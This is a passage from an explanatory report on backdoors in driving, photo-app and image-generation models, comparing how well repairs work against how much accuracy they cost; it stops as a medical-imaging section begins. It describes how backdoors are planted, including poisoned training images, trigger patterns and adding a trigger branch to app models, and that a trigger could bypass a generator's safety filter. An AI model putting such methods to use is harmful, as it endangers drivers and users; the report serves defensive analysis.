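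Ordinary safety testing would probably miss this backdoor. Burbano and colleagues ran Acero, a program that searches for dangerous manoeuvres, 30 times on each controller. It found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller. Acero always tries to bring the two cars closer together, whereas this attack first has to let the gap widen.

The defence limits how strongly the car can amplify any repeated disturbance:

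minimise L(K), subject to ‖G‖∞ < γ for every dataset within ε of the recorded one

Here K holds the controller's parameters, L measures how badly the controller performs on the recorded data, and ‖G‖∞ is the largest factor by which the controlled car amplifies a disturbance of any frequency. The developer chooses the limit γ. The condition covers infinitely many datasets, which include the original clean data if the attacker changed no data point by more than ε. For LQR controllers, a single condition that standard software can handle replaces the separate conditions for each dataset.

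Burbano and colleagues say the defence provably prevents the attack. The proof covers only LQR controllers and alterations smaller than ε, and it bounds the amplification rather than directly ruling out crashes. In several simulations with the defence, the attacker caused no crashes. The protected controller also responded to disturbances much like an untampered one, so the defence seems to reduce performance only slightly.

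A simpler defence, which penalises large parameters during tuning, reduced the amplification for PID controllers but not for the LQR controller in cruise control. Such proofs are feasible because a controller has only a few parameters, but no comparable guarantee exists for the networks that process street scenes.

### Signs, lanes and riders

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. A backdoor can make it mislabel a sign or miss it entirely. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of backdoor on photographs of real signs that carried a physical trigger. Signs vanished from the output in 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the detector, compared with 84% to 98% when the researchers added the trigger by computer. The attacker in these tests controls the training process. Attackers who could only poison the data rarely made signs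 vanish reliably, so this kind of backdoor is less likely in a model that a company trains itself.

Lane detectors are also vulnerable to backdoors. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), researchers put an everyday object at different positions on the road in four real driving scenes. In all four, the detector failed to mark the lanes correctly, even when the lighting changed or other traffic was in the way.

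*BadDreamer* (2026) describes a backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts the next moments of video so that a planner can act on them. The backdoor erased a rider from the predicted video. An untampered system planned to steer left to avoid the rider, while the backdoored one planned to drive straight on. The researchers compared the planned paths without letting the car carry them out.

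None of these experiments involved a vehicle in public service. Burbano and colleagues call their attack theoretical, and neither they nor Dunnett and colleagues cite any backdoor attack on a deployed vehicle. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because an investigator could easily mistake a failure triggered by a backdoor for an ordinary software error.

### From a wrong output to a crash

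One wrong output rarely causes a crash, because a car looks at the same sign many times as it approaches. The distance it needs to stop is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2b)

where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and b the deceleration. Assume a speed of 50 km/h, a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 3 m/s². The car then needs about 39 metres. If its camera can read a stop sign from 60 metres away and takes ten pictures a second, the car gets about 15 pictures before it has to start braking.

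Suppose the car decides whether a sign is present by majority vote over those 15 pictures. If the detector misses the sign in 5% of pictures, and the misses are independent, the majority is wrong in about two of every ten million approaches. If a backdoor hides the sign in 60% of pictures, the majority is wrong 79% of the time, and at 85% it is almost always wrong.

Voting across repeated pictures of a sign reduces ordinary errors but strengthens any backdoor that works more than half the time. The difference is smaller in practice because real errors are not independent, since a branch that hides part of the sign in one picture will hide it in the next. Repeated pictures still raise the harm ratio, because voting corrects more ordinary errors than triggered ones.

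Experiments with video support this. In *CIS-BA* (2025), researchers filmed triggered objects in clips of 660 to 1,920 frames while the distance, angle and lighting changed. The backdoor worked in at least 99.5% of frames. The clips did not show driving, and the objects were at most 12 metres from the camera. BadDreamer worked more reliably when the trigger appeared in all four past frames the model uses than when it appeared in only some.

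Late braking helps in a similar way. Braking hard at 7 m/s², the car in the example needs only about 21 metres to stop, so it can miss the sign at first and still stop in time if it reads the later pictures correctly. But a sticker that stays on the sign affects the later pictures too.

Radar or lidar can detect a pedestrian or a stopped truck that the camera misses, whatever the reason, but they are little help in reading signs. A stored map can show where permanent stop signs are, but it won't show a temporary sign at roadworks, and an attacker can choose such a sign for that reason.

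These checks work only if they are independent of the part with the backdoor. A second camera that feeds the same model adds no protection against a backdoor in that model. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a modular system confines risks to separate modules, whereas a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) processes sensor data and driving decisions in one shared representation. A backdoor in the controller avoids most checks because it acts after them. In the cruise-control attack, the car crashed even though its sensors measured the gap correctly.

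A human driver is the last check in cars that only assist with driving. In the crash that Burbano and colleagues describe, the car behaved oddly for several seconds before the collision, so an attentive driver might have taken over. The driver would have had much less time to react to the attacker's last braking, which came at 11 seconds, because the car behind was still accelerating a moment later. A remote operator can help choose how a stationary car should continue, but can hardly stop a car that is about to enter a junction.

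### Repairs tested on lanes and signs

Early attempts to repair backdoored driving models had poor results. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024), 50 rounds of retraining on clean data lowered attack success by only about 7%. Pruning a few neurons did not affect the backdoor, and pruning more made clean performance fall faster.

Detectors were no easier to repair. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), a backdoored detector still scored under 13% on triggered images after retraining, and more pruning did not help. The researchers suspect that the backdoor and the ordinary task use some of the same neurons.

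These methods come from image classification. A detector makes many predictions at once, most of them about background, so the signal from one damaged object gets lost. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, designed a repair for detectors. For each clean image, it picks one object and computes a small disturbance inside the object's box that makes the detector mislabel or lose it. It then retrains the detector to handle the disturbed image, with an extra penalty on the predictions for that object:

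penalty = log(1 + e^(τ − s_true)) + log(1 + e^(s_other − τ))

Here s_true is the detector's score for the correct label, s_other is its highest score for any other label, and τ is the score above which it reports an object. The first term pushes the correct label's score above τ, so that the detector reports the sign again. The second pushes the scores of wrong labels below τ.

The table shows median results on traffic signs with about 100 clean images. Clean performance is measured by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds objects, labels them correctly and doesn't report objects that aren't there. *BadDet+* had reported attack success rates of 83% to 93% on the same three detectors before any repair.

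| Repair | Clean mAP, as share of its value before repair | Mislabelling attacks: triggered signs still detected correctly | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 105% | 36% | 72% |
| Pruning | 102% | 13% | 87% |
| FT-SAM | 93% | 43% | 65% |
| New repair, gentler version | 99% | 92% | 7% |
| New repair, stronger version | 91% | 86% | 4% |

The gentler version picks objects at random and worsens the detector's classification of them in any direction. The stronger version picks objects the detector already recognises well and steers it towards either mislabelling or missing them, whichever is easier to cause. The stronger version lowered median attack success by another 3.5 percentage points but lost about 9% of clean mAP.

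Even that gain is doubtful on signs. After the stronger version, fewer triggered signs were correctly detected, and disappearance attacks succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 10% after the gentler one. Dunnett and colleagues still recommend the stronger version as more dependable overall, mainly because it did better on everyday photographs and with scarce data. With about 25 sign images, it held attack success to 11%, while the nearest version they tested of the other approach left it at 43% and lost more clean mAP.

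Applying a repair more strongly can also make a disappearance attack more successful. As the researchers pruned more of a detector, these attacks succeeded more and more often, because a detector that misses ordinary signs also misses triggered ones. Increasing the weight of the penalty had the same effect on one detector. A developer who accepts a large loss of clean performance for safety may therefore end up with a detector that misses more signs, both with and without the trigger.

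*ODPure* (2026) defends a detector by cleaning each image before the detector receives it, which avoids changing the model. Against a disappearance attack, it lowered attack success to 20.8% and raised mAP to 76.7%, about the level of an untampered detector. However, the researchers tested it on everyday photographs, not driving footage.

### When the stop sign must still be read

A car needs to detect stop signs, so recovery accuracy matters more here than attack success. After ordinary retraining, only 36% of the triggered signs in the table were detected correctly. Even after the best repair, about 8% were not. The medians also don't show the long tail of worse results. Recovery varied more on photographs of physical triggers than on digital ones, probably because of lighting, viewing angle and print quality.

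A detector can report the same sign twice, once under the wrong label and once under the right one, which complicates the scoring. In the *BadDet+* experiments, an older mislabelling attack on one detector succeeded on 94% of signs, yet the detector also reported the correct label for 98% of them. Whether the car stops depends on how the planner handles the two conflicting labels. If it takes the more cautious one, the attack might do almost no harm despite its 94% success rate.

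The severity of a backdoor also depends on which error it causes. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Deep Neural Networks via Strategic Retraining*, Dhonthi, Hahn and Hashemi (2022) planted a backdoor that made a network classify every marked sign as a stop sign. A car with this backdoor would stop where it shouldn't, which is usually less severe than failing to stop. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker wanted can't tell which of these failures a repair would prevent.

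### Why average accuracy is the wrong unit

Suppose a repair lowers accuracy by one percentage point on one kind of object and leaves everything else unchanged. The table compares two cases, using invented figures for 10,000 objects a car encounters.

| | Parking signs | Distant pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all objects | 40% | 5% |
| Extra errors | 40 | 5 |
| Fall in overall accuracy (points) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
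| Assumed harm per error (units) | 0.01 | 10 |
| Added harm (units) | 0.4 | 50 |

The loss of accuracy on pedestrians barely lowers the average, but it does 125 times as much harm as the loss on parking signs. A limit on overall accuracy loss would reject the repair that affects parking signs before the one that affects pedestrians.

The distance at which a car must detect an object also depends on the car's speed. With hard braking and a half-second delay, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 69 metres from 100 km/h. A repair that weakens detection beyond 50 metres would do little harm in town but could be deadly on a fast road. A developer therefore needs separate limits on lost accuracy for each class of object and for the distances at which the car still has to act.

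Using mAP doesn't solve this problem. It averages over classes, which stops common classes from dominating the score but ignores how dangerous errors in each class are. In the *BadDet+* experiments it also averages over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the detector's box must fit the object, so a fall in mAP can mean missed pedestrians or slightly misplaced boxes. The results for the sign repairs cover broad categories of sign, so they don't show what happened to stop signs in particular. Song and colleagues found that one class of German signs lost 25 points while overall accuracy rose, which suggests that a developer should check stop signs separately.

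Even the right per-class figure measures performance on images rather than driving. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through corrupted text inputs, argues that researchers can't judge the safety consequences from errors in planned paths alone and have to let the simulated car keep driving. In its simulations, some deviations led to collisions or wrong-lane driving, while others hid one failure and introduced another.

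### Crashes and braking without an attacker

The case against aggressive defences is strong in driving, because ordinary errors already cause crashes. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model in 24 simulated reconstructions of road scenes, adding a stationary vehicle and letting the model replan repeatedly as it approached. The share of runs with a front collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Of 18 scenes that the model had driven cleanly, 13 ended in a collision once the vehicle was added. Nobody had tampered with the model. Seeing repeated images didn't help, because the model made the same mistake each time, as a backdoored model would.

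A backdoor repair that makes driving failures even slightly more common increases the risk in every repaired car. There is little direct evidence of how much these repairs worsen driving, but *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) provides a hint. It reports that a baseline model, which had not been attacked, drove slightly worse overall after retraining on additional simulated data. Most repairs include this kind of retraining, usually with far less data.

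Making a car more cautious can make it drive worse when there is no hazard. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers trained driving models further on situations the models had handled badly. One model then avoided a collision in 74.0% of hazard scenes, up from 55.9%. But in matching scenes without the hazard, its rate of unnecessary braking rose to 12.8%, and it made less progress.

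Hazards are much rarer on real roads than in that test. If one scene in 1,000 contained a hazard, the additional training would prevent about 181 collisions in a million scenes and cause up to 128,000 needless brakings, or about 700 for each collision prevented. If more than one in 700 needless brakings led to an equally bad crash, the training would do more harm than good. The same study includes a model that avoided every collision because it hardly moved, much as a ruined classifier can have an attack success rate of zero.

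Input filters can also cause needless braking. At ten pictures a second, a filter that wrongly rejects 5% of clean pictures, the rate in the earlier STRIP example, would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. No car could brake for each of them. If the car reacted only to five alarms in a row, and the alarms were independent, it would brake needlessly about once in 89 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would still brake needlessly about 112 times a day. False alarms tend to cluster in successive pictures, so the real number would probably be higher.

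Scanners also flag untampered models. Dhonthi and colleagues scanned three traffic-sign classifiers that they had trained on clean data and found backdoor-like patterns in all three. Pasting such a pattern onto an image changed the answer in 67% to 76% of cases. Repairing these models could still be worthwhile, because the patterns are real weaknesses and some could match things a car might meet on the road. To limit the harm from repair, Dhonthi and colleagues stop retraining once accuracy has dropped by a preset amount, even if the scanner still finds a backdoor.

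### A worked example: stopping at stop signs

The break-even rule from the previous section needs numbers for a particular function. This example uses a fleet of 100,000 cars that each approach about 27 stop signs a day, or about a billion a year across the fleet. A manufacturer could estimate the harm of ordinary errors from its own crash and braking records, but it has no such records for triggered failures. Every number in the table is assumed. The last column shows how far each would have to change, with the others fixed, to reverse the result.

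| Assumption | Value | Result reverses if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has a backdoor | 1% | above 2.5% |
| Approaches with a trigger, if it has one | 1 in 100,000 | more than 1 in 40,000 |
| Triggered misses that the repair prevents | 80% | never |
| Extra clean stop signs missed after the repair | 1 in 10,000 | fewer than 1 in 25,000 |
| Crashes per ordinary missed sign | 1 in 1,000 | fewer than 1 in 2,500 |
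| Crashes per triggered missed sign | 1 in 2 | never |

The repair makes the fleet miss 100,000 more clean stop signs, which causes 100 crashes. The backdoor is expected to be triggered in 100 approaches to stop signs. The repair prevents 80 misses in those approaches, and so 40 crashes. On these numbers, the repair causes more crashes than it prevents, so the manufacturer should not apply it.

A better repair or a more skilful attacker would not change this. The repair would avoid 50 crashes if it prevented every triggered miss, or 80 if every triggered miss caused a crash. Both changes together would only make the number of crashes avoided equal to the number the repair causes. The result depends much more on how likely a backdoor is, how often triggers appear and how many clean signs the repaired model misses. The manufacturer can measure only the last of these, and doing so requires many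 test drives past signs, because a good repair and a bad one differ by only a few missed signs in 100,000.

Needless braking makes the repair look worse. If the repaired car brakes for no reason on one approach in 10,000, and one such braking in 10,000 causes a crash, the repair adds another 10 crashes per billion approaches.

A stored map can reverse the result, but only if it works better against ordinary errors than against the attacker. If the map catches 90% of all missed signs, the repair adds 10 crashes from missed signs and prevents 4, so it still causes more crashes than it prevents. If the attacker uses temporary signs that are not on the map, the repair still adds those 10 crashes but prevents 40. It also adds 10 crashes from needless braking, which leaves 20 fewer crashes overall. Good protection against ordinary errors can therefore strengthen the case for an aggressive defence,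 because it makes lost accuracy less harmful.

Better information about the particular model can also reverse the decision. The repair prevents about 4,000 crashes a year if the model has a backdoor and none if it doesn't. Suppose a scanner flags 80% of backdoored models and 25% of clean ones, as in the earlier example of the company with 1,000 models. A flagged model then has a 3.1% chance of containing a backdoor, which is above the 2.5% threshold and justifies the repair. A model that passes the scan has a chance below 0.3%.

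Scanners for object detectors may not be that good. Scanners built for classifiers assume one label per image. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), ODSCAN, a leading scanner for detectors, fails when the attack isn't tied to a particular pair of classes, and another scanner works only on one type of detector. The *BadDet+* disappearance attack can affect any kind of sign, so ODSCAN would probably miss it. If a scanner flagged only 50% of backdoored detectors and had the same false-alarm rate, a flagged detector would have about a 2% chance of containing a backdoor, and the manufacturer should again leave it unrepaired.

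## Consumer image processing

Phones and photo apps use neural networks to tag and sort pictures, improve their quality, remove backgrounds, apply filters and generate pictures from a written description (a prompt). The table gives examples of what a backdoor could do. Researchers have demonstrated backdoors in enhancement and generation, and tagging is ordinary classification. The rows on background removal and filters are guesses.

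| Function | What a backdoor could do | Who would be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and tagging | Attach an insulting tag, or hide pictures from searches | The owner and the people in the picture |
| Enhancement | Replace the photo, or add a faint pattern that misleads another program | The owner, or users of the other program |
| Background removal | Leave a private detail in, or cut a person out | The people in the picture |
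| Filters | Spoil the picture | Mostly the owner |
| Generation | Insert an advertisement, or produce an insulting or illegal picture | The user, the people shown and sometimes the public |

Many of these models run on the phone, so anyone who has the app also has the model. *DeepPayload* (2021) describes how an attacker can add a small trigger detector to a finished model, along with a branch that changes the output when the trigger appears. The researchers found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, some of them popular or important for security. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), researchers collected 38,387 apps, extracted 89 models and achieved a higher attack success rate than DeepPayload with less damage to normal performance.

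Both studies are demonstrations. There seems to be no well-documented case of a criminal planting a backdoor in a consumer photo app, though such a case could easily go unnoticed, as with cars. So the share of inputs that carry a trigger is even more of a guess here than in driving.

### Measuring quality instead of accuracy

Clean accuracy still works for a tagging model, but a sharpened photo is not simply right or wrong. Researchers instead measure how close it comes to a good reference picture, most often with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

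PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the two pictures' pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR is better. At 30 dB, a typical pixel is off by about 8 levels. A fall of 0.2 dB raises the squared error by about 5%, and a fall of 3 dB doubles it.

A rule of thumb from video compression treats a difference of about 0.5 dB as visible, but how much the errors matter depends heavily on where they are. Brightening a whole picture by 8 levels gives a PSNR of about 30 dB, and few people would mind. An error of 80 levels confined to a face that fills 1% of the picture gives the same PSNR and ruins the photo. Similarly, a mean loss of 0.1 dB over many pictures could come from one picture in 100 losing 10 dB.

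Two other measures are meant to match human judgement more closely. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS compares the features a trained network extracts from each picture, and a lower value means the pictures look more alike.

A generator has no single correct picture to compare with, so researchers compare collections of pictures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) does this with features from a trained network:

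FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and generated pictures, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID is better. There is no agreed threshold for the change in FID that users notice, and a few ruined pictures among thousands would barely change the score.

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in image generators, adds a score that is closer to clean accuracy. For example, if the prompt describes three black dogs on a beach, a language model checks whether the picture contains a dog, three dogs, three black dogs and a beach. The score is the share of these checks that the picture passes.

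### Backdoors in enhancement

*I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in networks that remove noise from photos or enlarge them. When the trigger was present, the network produced an unrelated picture of a bug. The attacker trains the model and offers it for download.

A classifier's backdoor only has to change one label, whereas this one has to produce a whole picture. Simple triggers got in the way of the ordinary task. With a small patch as the trigger, one denoiser's SSIM on clean photos fell from 0.894 to 0.737. Jiang and colleagues therefore computed a faint pattern that already pushed the network's output towards the bug, changing each pixel value by at most 15 levels. They then trained the network on two losses:

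L_clean = ‖F(x) − y‖ and L_backdoor = ‖F(x + t) − y*‖

A backdoored denoising network is trained to clean noisy photos and to output the attacker's picture when a trigger is present, with a separate loss for each task. When the two losses required conflicting changes to the weights, one training method removed the part of the backdoor's update that would have harmed denoising.

With that method, the output for triggered photos matched the bug almost perfectly in all five denoisers, with SSIM above 0.998. SSIM on clean photos changed by about 0.01 at most, and rose slightly in two of the five, so a check on ordinary picture quality would not reveal the backdoor.

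The defences tested did not remove the backdoor. Retraining on 10% of the original data for 50 rounds left both the quality on clean photos and the attack almost unchanged. Compressing the input photos reduced quality on clean photos more than it weakened the attack. STRIP, the input filter that blends pictures together, failed because blending destroyed the trigger, so triggered photos behaved like clean ones.

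An attacker who can only poison training data faces another obstacle. Each training example for an image enlarger includes the desired large picture, and if the attacker's picture replaced it, the swap would be easy to spot. In *BadSR*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) instead made small changes to the large picture so that a network would extract features like those of the attacker's picture. They poisoned 10% of the training data.

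Across five image enlargers, attack success was 81% to 90%, while PSNR on clean pictures fell by only 0.05 to 0.19 dB. An attack counted as successful if a separate classifier detected the attacker's features in the output. The enlargers did not reproduce the attacker's full picture, so a person might see little wrong with the result. Attack success stayed at 70% or more when the training inputs had fewer levels per pixel. Stronger JPEG compression of the inputs weakened the attack, but developers of enlargers generally avoid training on pictures of such low quality.

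*BadRefSR* (2025) extends backdoors to image enlargers that take detail from a second photo. Research on repairs is much further behind research on attacks. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues found a repair that removed a backdoor with a small, known loss of quality.

### Backdoors in generators

Most research on image generators uses Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. A trigger can be an ordinary phrase or something the user can't see. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists one attack in which the phrase "beautiful dog" produces a zebra instead of a dog, and another in which an invisible character adds a patch to the picture.

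In tests by Lin and colleagues, a backdoor attack called EvilEdit needed about 17 seconds and no training data to make an image generator replace dogs with cats, and it succeeded 61% of the time. Another attack, RickRolling, succeeded 97% of the time, but its images left out nearly everything else in the prompt, which a user would be more likely to notice.

Quality measures hardly reveal these backdoors either. In *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), a backdoored Stable Diffusion 3 had only a slightly higher FID than the clean model, and its images matched clean prompts about as well.

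Defences can change quality far more than the attack did. The table shows Lin and colleagues' results for backdoors that produce one fixed picture, with the scores after each defence calculated from the changes they report. The last two columns give the squared difference between the output and the attacker's picture, so a rise means the backdoor works less well.

| Attack | Defence | FID before | FID after | Difference before | Difference after |
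|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 18.2 | 18.6 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | Elijah | 13.5 | 15.0 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 19.7 | 31.4 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| InviBackdoor | Elijah | 58.2 | 18.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VillanDiffusion, with prompts | T2IShield | 28.8 | 64.6 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| VillanDiffusion, with prompts | Changing the prompt's wording | 28.8 | 138.8 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

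Elijah, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the model, disrupted the BadDiffusion backdoor with almost no loss of image quality. But the first four rows use a small generator that makes CIFAR-10 pictures without prompts. The prompt-based model is closer to a consumer product, and both of its defences more than doubled its FID.

In the InviBackdoor row, FID improved by 39 points although the backdoor survived, so a gain in image quality does not show that a defence has worked. The attack had damaged the generator, and the retraining probably repaired it, much as retraining improved the undertrained classifiers that Xu and colleagues found in BackdoorBench.

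In a second set of tests, on backdoors that replace dogs with cats, T2IShield reduced every score to exactly zero, including accuracy on clean prompts. The defence may have ruined the pictures, or the zeros may be an artefact of the scoring, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy the defence loses.

A milder approach is to change the prompt instead of the model. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each prompt so that its meaning is further from the original but the picture should look similar. For example, "latte coffee" becomes "beige beverage". Smaller changes may not help because a backdoor can spread to related words. One backdoor for "beautiful cat" still worked on "pretty neko".

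A comparison of defences against a single EvilEdit backdoor shows the trade-off. Ordinary paraphrasing gave an FID of 11 but left attack success at 99% or more. Replacing as many words as possible with synonyms raised FID to 49 and still didn't stop the attack. PEPPER cut attack success to about 1% or less with an FID of 38. Changing individual characters as well as words did worse than PEPPER on both, with an FID of 85 and attack success between 32% and 63%, depending on how success was measured.

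PEPPER was less reliable against other backdoors. On longer prompts, one VillanDiffusion attack still succeeded 73% to 81% of the time despite PEPPER. Long prompts alone weakened several attacks and stopped EvilEdit entirely, so tests on short prompts may overstate the danger to people who write detailed ones.

Stronger repairs to the model itself face the same trade-off as in classifiers. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), attack success stayed above 97% when researchers pruned up to 30% of the model. Heavier pruning suppressed the backdoor but made the pictures worse. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) reports that further training weakened its backdoors only gradually. Existing detectors scored between 8% and 66% on F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are genuine.

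Newer detectors may do better, but their scores need careful interpretation. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. Triggers would probably be far rarer in real use, so most alarms could be false, as with input filters for classifiers.

### The case for a light defence

Most failures in a photo app are easy to see and undo. A user who gets a picture of a bug can delete it and go back to the original, if the app kept it. But a repair to the model that lowers quality affects every picture, and the user can't undo it.

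Some precautions reduce the harm without changing the model's weights. An app can keep the original photo, ask before deleting anything, and check that its model file matches the developer's copy. The file check would catch a branch that someone added to a finished model, but not a backdoor that came from the developer's own training data.

The following table applies the break-even rule to photo tags and to the earlier stop-sign example. All three columns use invented harm figures and assume a 1% chance of a backdoor, a trigger in one of every 100,000 inputs if the backdoor exists, and a repair that prevents 80% of triggered failures.

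| | Photo tag: harmless mistake | Photo tag: insulting label | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of an ordinary error | 1 cent | 1 cent | 0.001 crashes |
| Harm of a triggered failure | 2 cents | $20 | 0.5 crashes |
| Harm ratio | 2 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Largest acceptable rate of extra errors | 1 in 6.25 million | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Harm prevented per billion inputs | $1.60 | $1,600 | 40 crashes |

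The photo app should accept almost no loss of accuracy to stop an attacker who can only swap one harmless tag for another. If the attacker can produce an insulting label, the app should accept four times as many extra errors as the car, because the app's ordinary errors do so little harm that even a moderately harmful attack is many times worse than one of them.

The main reason to use a light defence in photo apps is therefore to save engineering effort, since preventing $1,600 of harm per billion pictures would not pay for much of it.

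### A small harm on a billion pictures

Even a mild repair can do more harm than it prevents at this scale. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. On a billion pictures, that adds 1.3 million wrong tags, or $13,000 of harm at 1 cent each. Under the table's assumptions, the repair prevents at most $1,600 of harm. The repair would be worthwhile only if triggers were about eight times as common or insulting labels about eight times as harmful.

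For image enhancement, the developer has to put a dollar value on worse pictures. Suppose a repair makes one picture in 1,000 visibly worse, and each does 1 cent of harm. Over a billion pictures, that adds up to $10,000 of harm, while the repair prevents 80 triggered failures. The repair breaks even if each failure does $125 of harm. If nobody can see or otherwise suffer from the change, the total harm is zero, however many pictures the app processes. PSNR alone isn't enough to tell whether the change does harm, so the developer would need to show people the pictures.

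Adding up tiny harms also raises a moral objection. By this arithmetic, 1.3 million wrong tags outweigh one person losing $10,000, although each wrong tag does little harm to anyone. Some philosophers hold that no number of trivial harms should outweigh a serious one. A developer who agrees would accept a greater loss of quality to prevent a serious failure, but the objection matters little when the triggered failure is itself trivial.

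### An offensive label

In 2015, Google Photos labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, and his friend as "gorillas". Google apologised, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The incident shows that a wrong automatic tag can insult people as well as waste a user's time, although no backdoor was involved. Deleting the label does not undo the insult, and widespread errors of this kind can demean people who never used the app.

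Google responded by removing "gorilla" from searches and image tags, a spokesperson confirmed to Wired. Wired reported that the app couldn't find chimpanzees either. The app still couldn't find gorillas eight years after the incident.

Google's block on the label "gorilla" in photos is one of the few public signs of how much function a consumer developer will give up to avoid a severe error. If one photo in 100,000 shows a gorilla, the block lowers overall accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, though accuracy on gorillas falls to zero. The block doesn't show how much quality Google would sacrifice on every photo, and developers rarely publish how much they would sacrifice for a backdoor defence.

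Blocking a label also stops a backdoor that targets it, because the block applies whatever caused the model to choose that label. But an attacker can pick another insult, and developers can't block every word that might offend in some context. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that in 2020 a Google image-labelling service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a "gun", which is a useful label in other pictures.

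Severe ordinary errors can strengthen the case against an aggressive repair. Suppose one in 10,000 wrong tags does $1,000 of harm and the rest do 1 cent each, so the average error does about 11 cents of harm. If a triggered insult does $20 of harm, the largest acceptable rate of extra errors drops from one in 6,250 to about one in 69,000.

### Generators that harm other people

The case for a light defence is weakest for image generators, because the person harmed may not be the user. A false picture of someone committing a crime can spread even after the user deletes it. Some pictures are illegal even to make, so a developer can't simply weigh them against a better FID (a measure of image quality).

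Triggers may also be far more common. If the attacker chooses an ordinary phrase, innocent users will type it without knowing it is a trigger. Suppose the chance of a backdoor is again 1%, but the phrase appears in one of every 1,000 prompts. Suppose a triggered picture does $100 of harm on average and an ordinary spoiled picture does 1 cent. A defence that prevents 80% of triggered failures is then worthwhile if it spoils less than 8% of all pictures.

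Chew and colleagues give a milder example, in which prompts containing "delicious burger" produce a McDonald's logo. Hidden advertising does less harm than a defamatory picture, but it is harder to notice. A user who asked for a burger may see nothing odd in the logo, so nobody reports the failure and it lasts much longer.

The user can also be the attacker. Lin and colleagues point out that a backdoor could bypass a generator's safety filter. Someone who knows the trigger can use it whenever they want, so an upper limit on attack success makes more sense here. The harm depends on whether that person could easily make the same picture with another, unrestricted generator.

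Checking finished pictures for illegal content can reduce this risk without changing the generator, as long as the check doesn't rely on the backdoored model. The check will block some harmless pictures and miss most defamation, because defamation depends on whether the scene shown is false.

### A photo model in an identity check

A bank might adopt a photo app's denoiser to clean up selfies before comparing them with identity documents. The weights would be the same, but a triggered failure could now let a thief into an account. A light defence that suited the photo app may be far too weak for the bank.

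Jiang and colleagues showed how a denoiser can pass an attack on to another model. Their backdoor made the denoiser add a faint pattern to the cleaned-up picture. The pattern fooled untampered image classifiers 72% to 86% of the time, although the researchers had computed it using a different classifier. They tested pictures of ordinary objects, not faces, so the results don't show how often a thief would pass an identity check.

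Training the classifiers to resist such patterns reduced attack success to between 36% and 46%, but lowered their accuracy by about 2.8%. The bank would bear that loss to defend against a backdoor in someone else's model.

Small losses in picture quality can also matter more in the new product. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the backdoored enlargers lowered later classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures by 1.4 to 4.3 points, even though the enlargers' PSNR on standard photo sets had fallen by less than 0.2 dB. A repair that leaves a photo looking unchanged could have a similar effect. The bank therefore needs to measure errors in its identity check before and after repairing the denoiser, and apply the break-even rule using the harm of a stolen account and the harm of wrongly refusing a customer.

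## Medical imaging, face recognition, malware detection and coding assistants

In the earlier examples, a photo app could justify losing more accuracy than a car, even though a crash is far worse than an insulting label. The table applies the same break-even rule to one use of a model in each of four other fields. The figures are invented because there seem to be no published harm ratios for backdoors in these fields. Every row uses a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor and a repair that prevents 80% of triggered failures.

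| Use | Harm ratio | Inputs with a trigger, if there is a backdoor | Largest acceptable rate of extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from chest X-rays | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Coding assistant | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Malware scanner | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Face recognition at a locked door | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 125 |

Diagnosis has by far the smallest acceptable loss of accuracy of the four, even though most people would probably call its failures the most severe. This is because of the consequences of each kind of mistake and who can present a trigger.

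### Medical imaging

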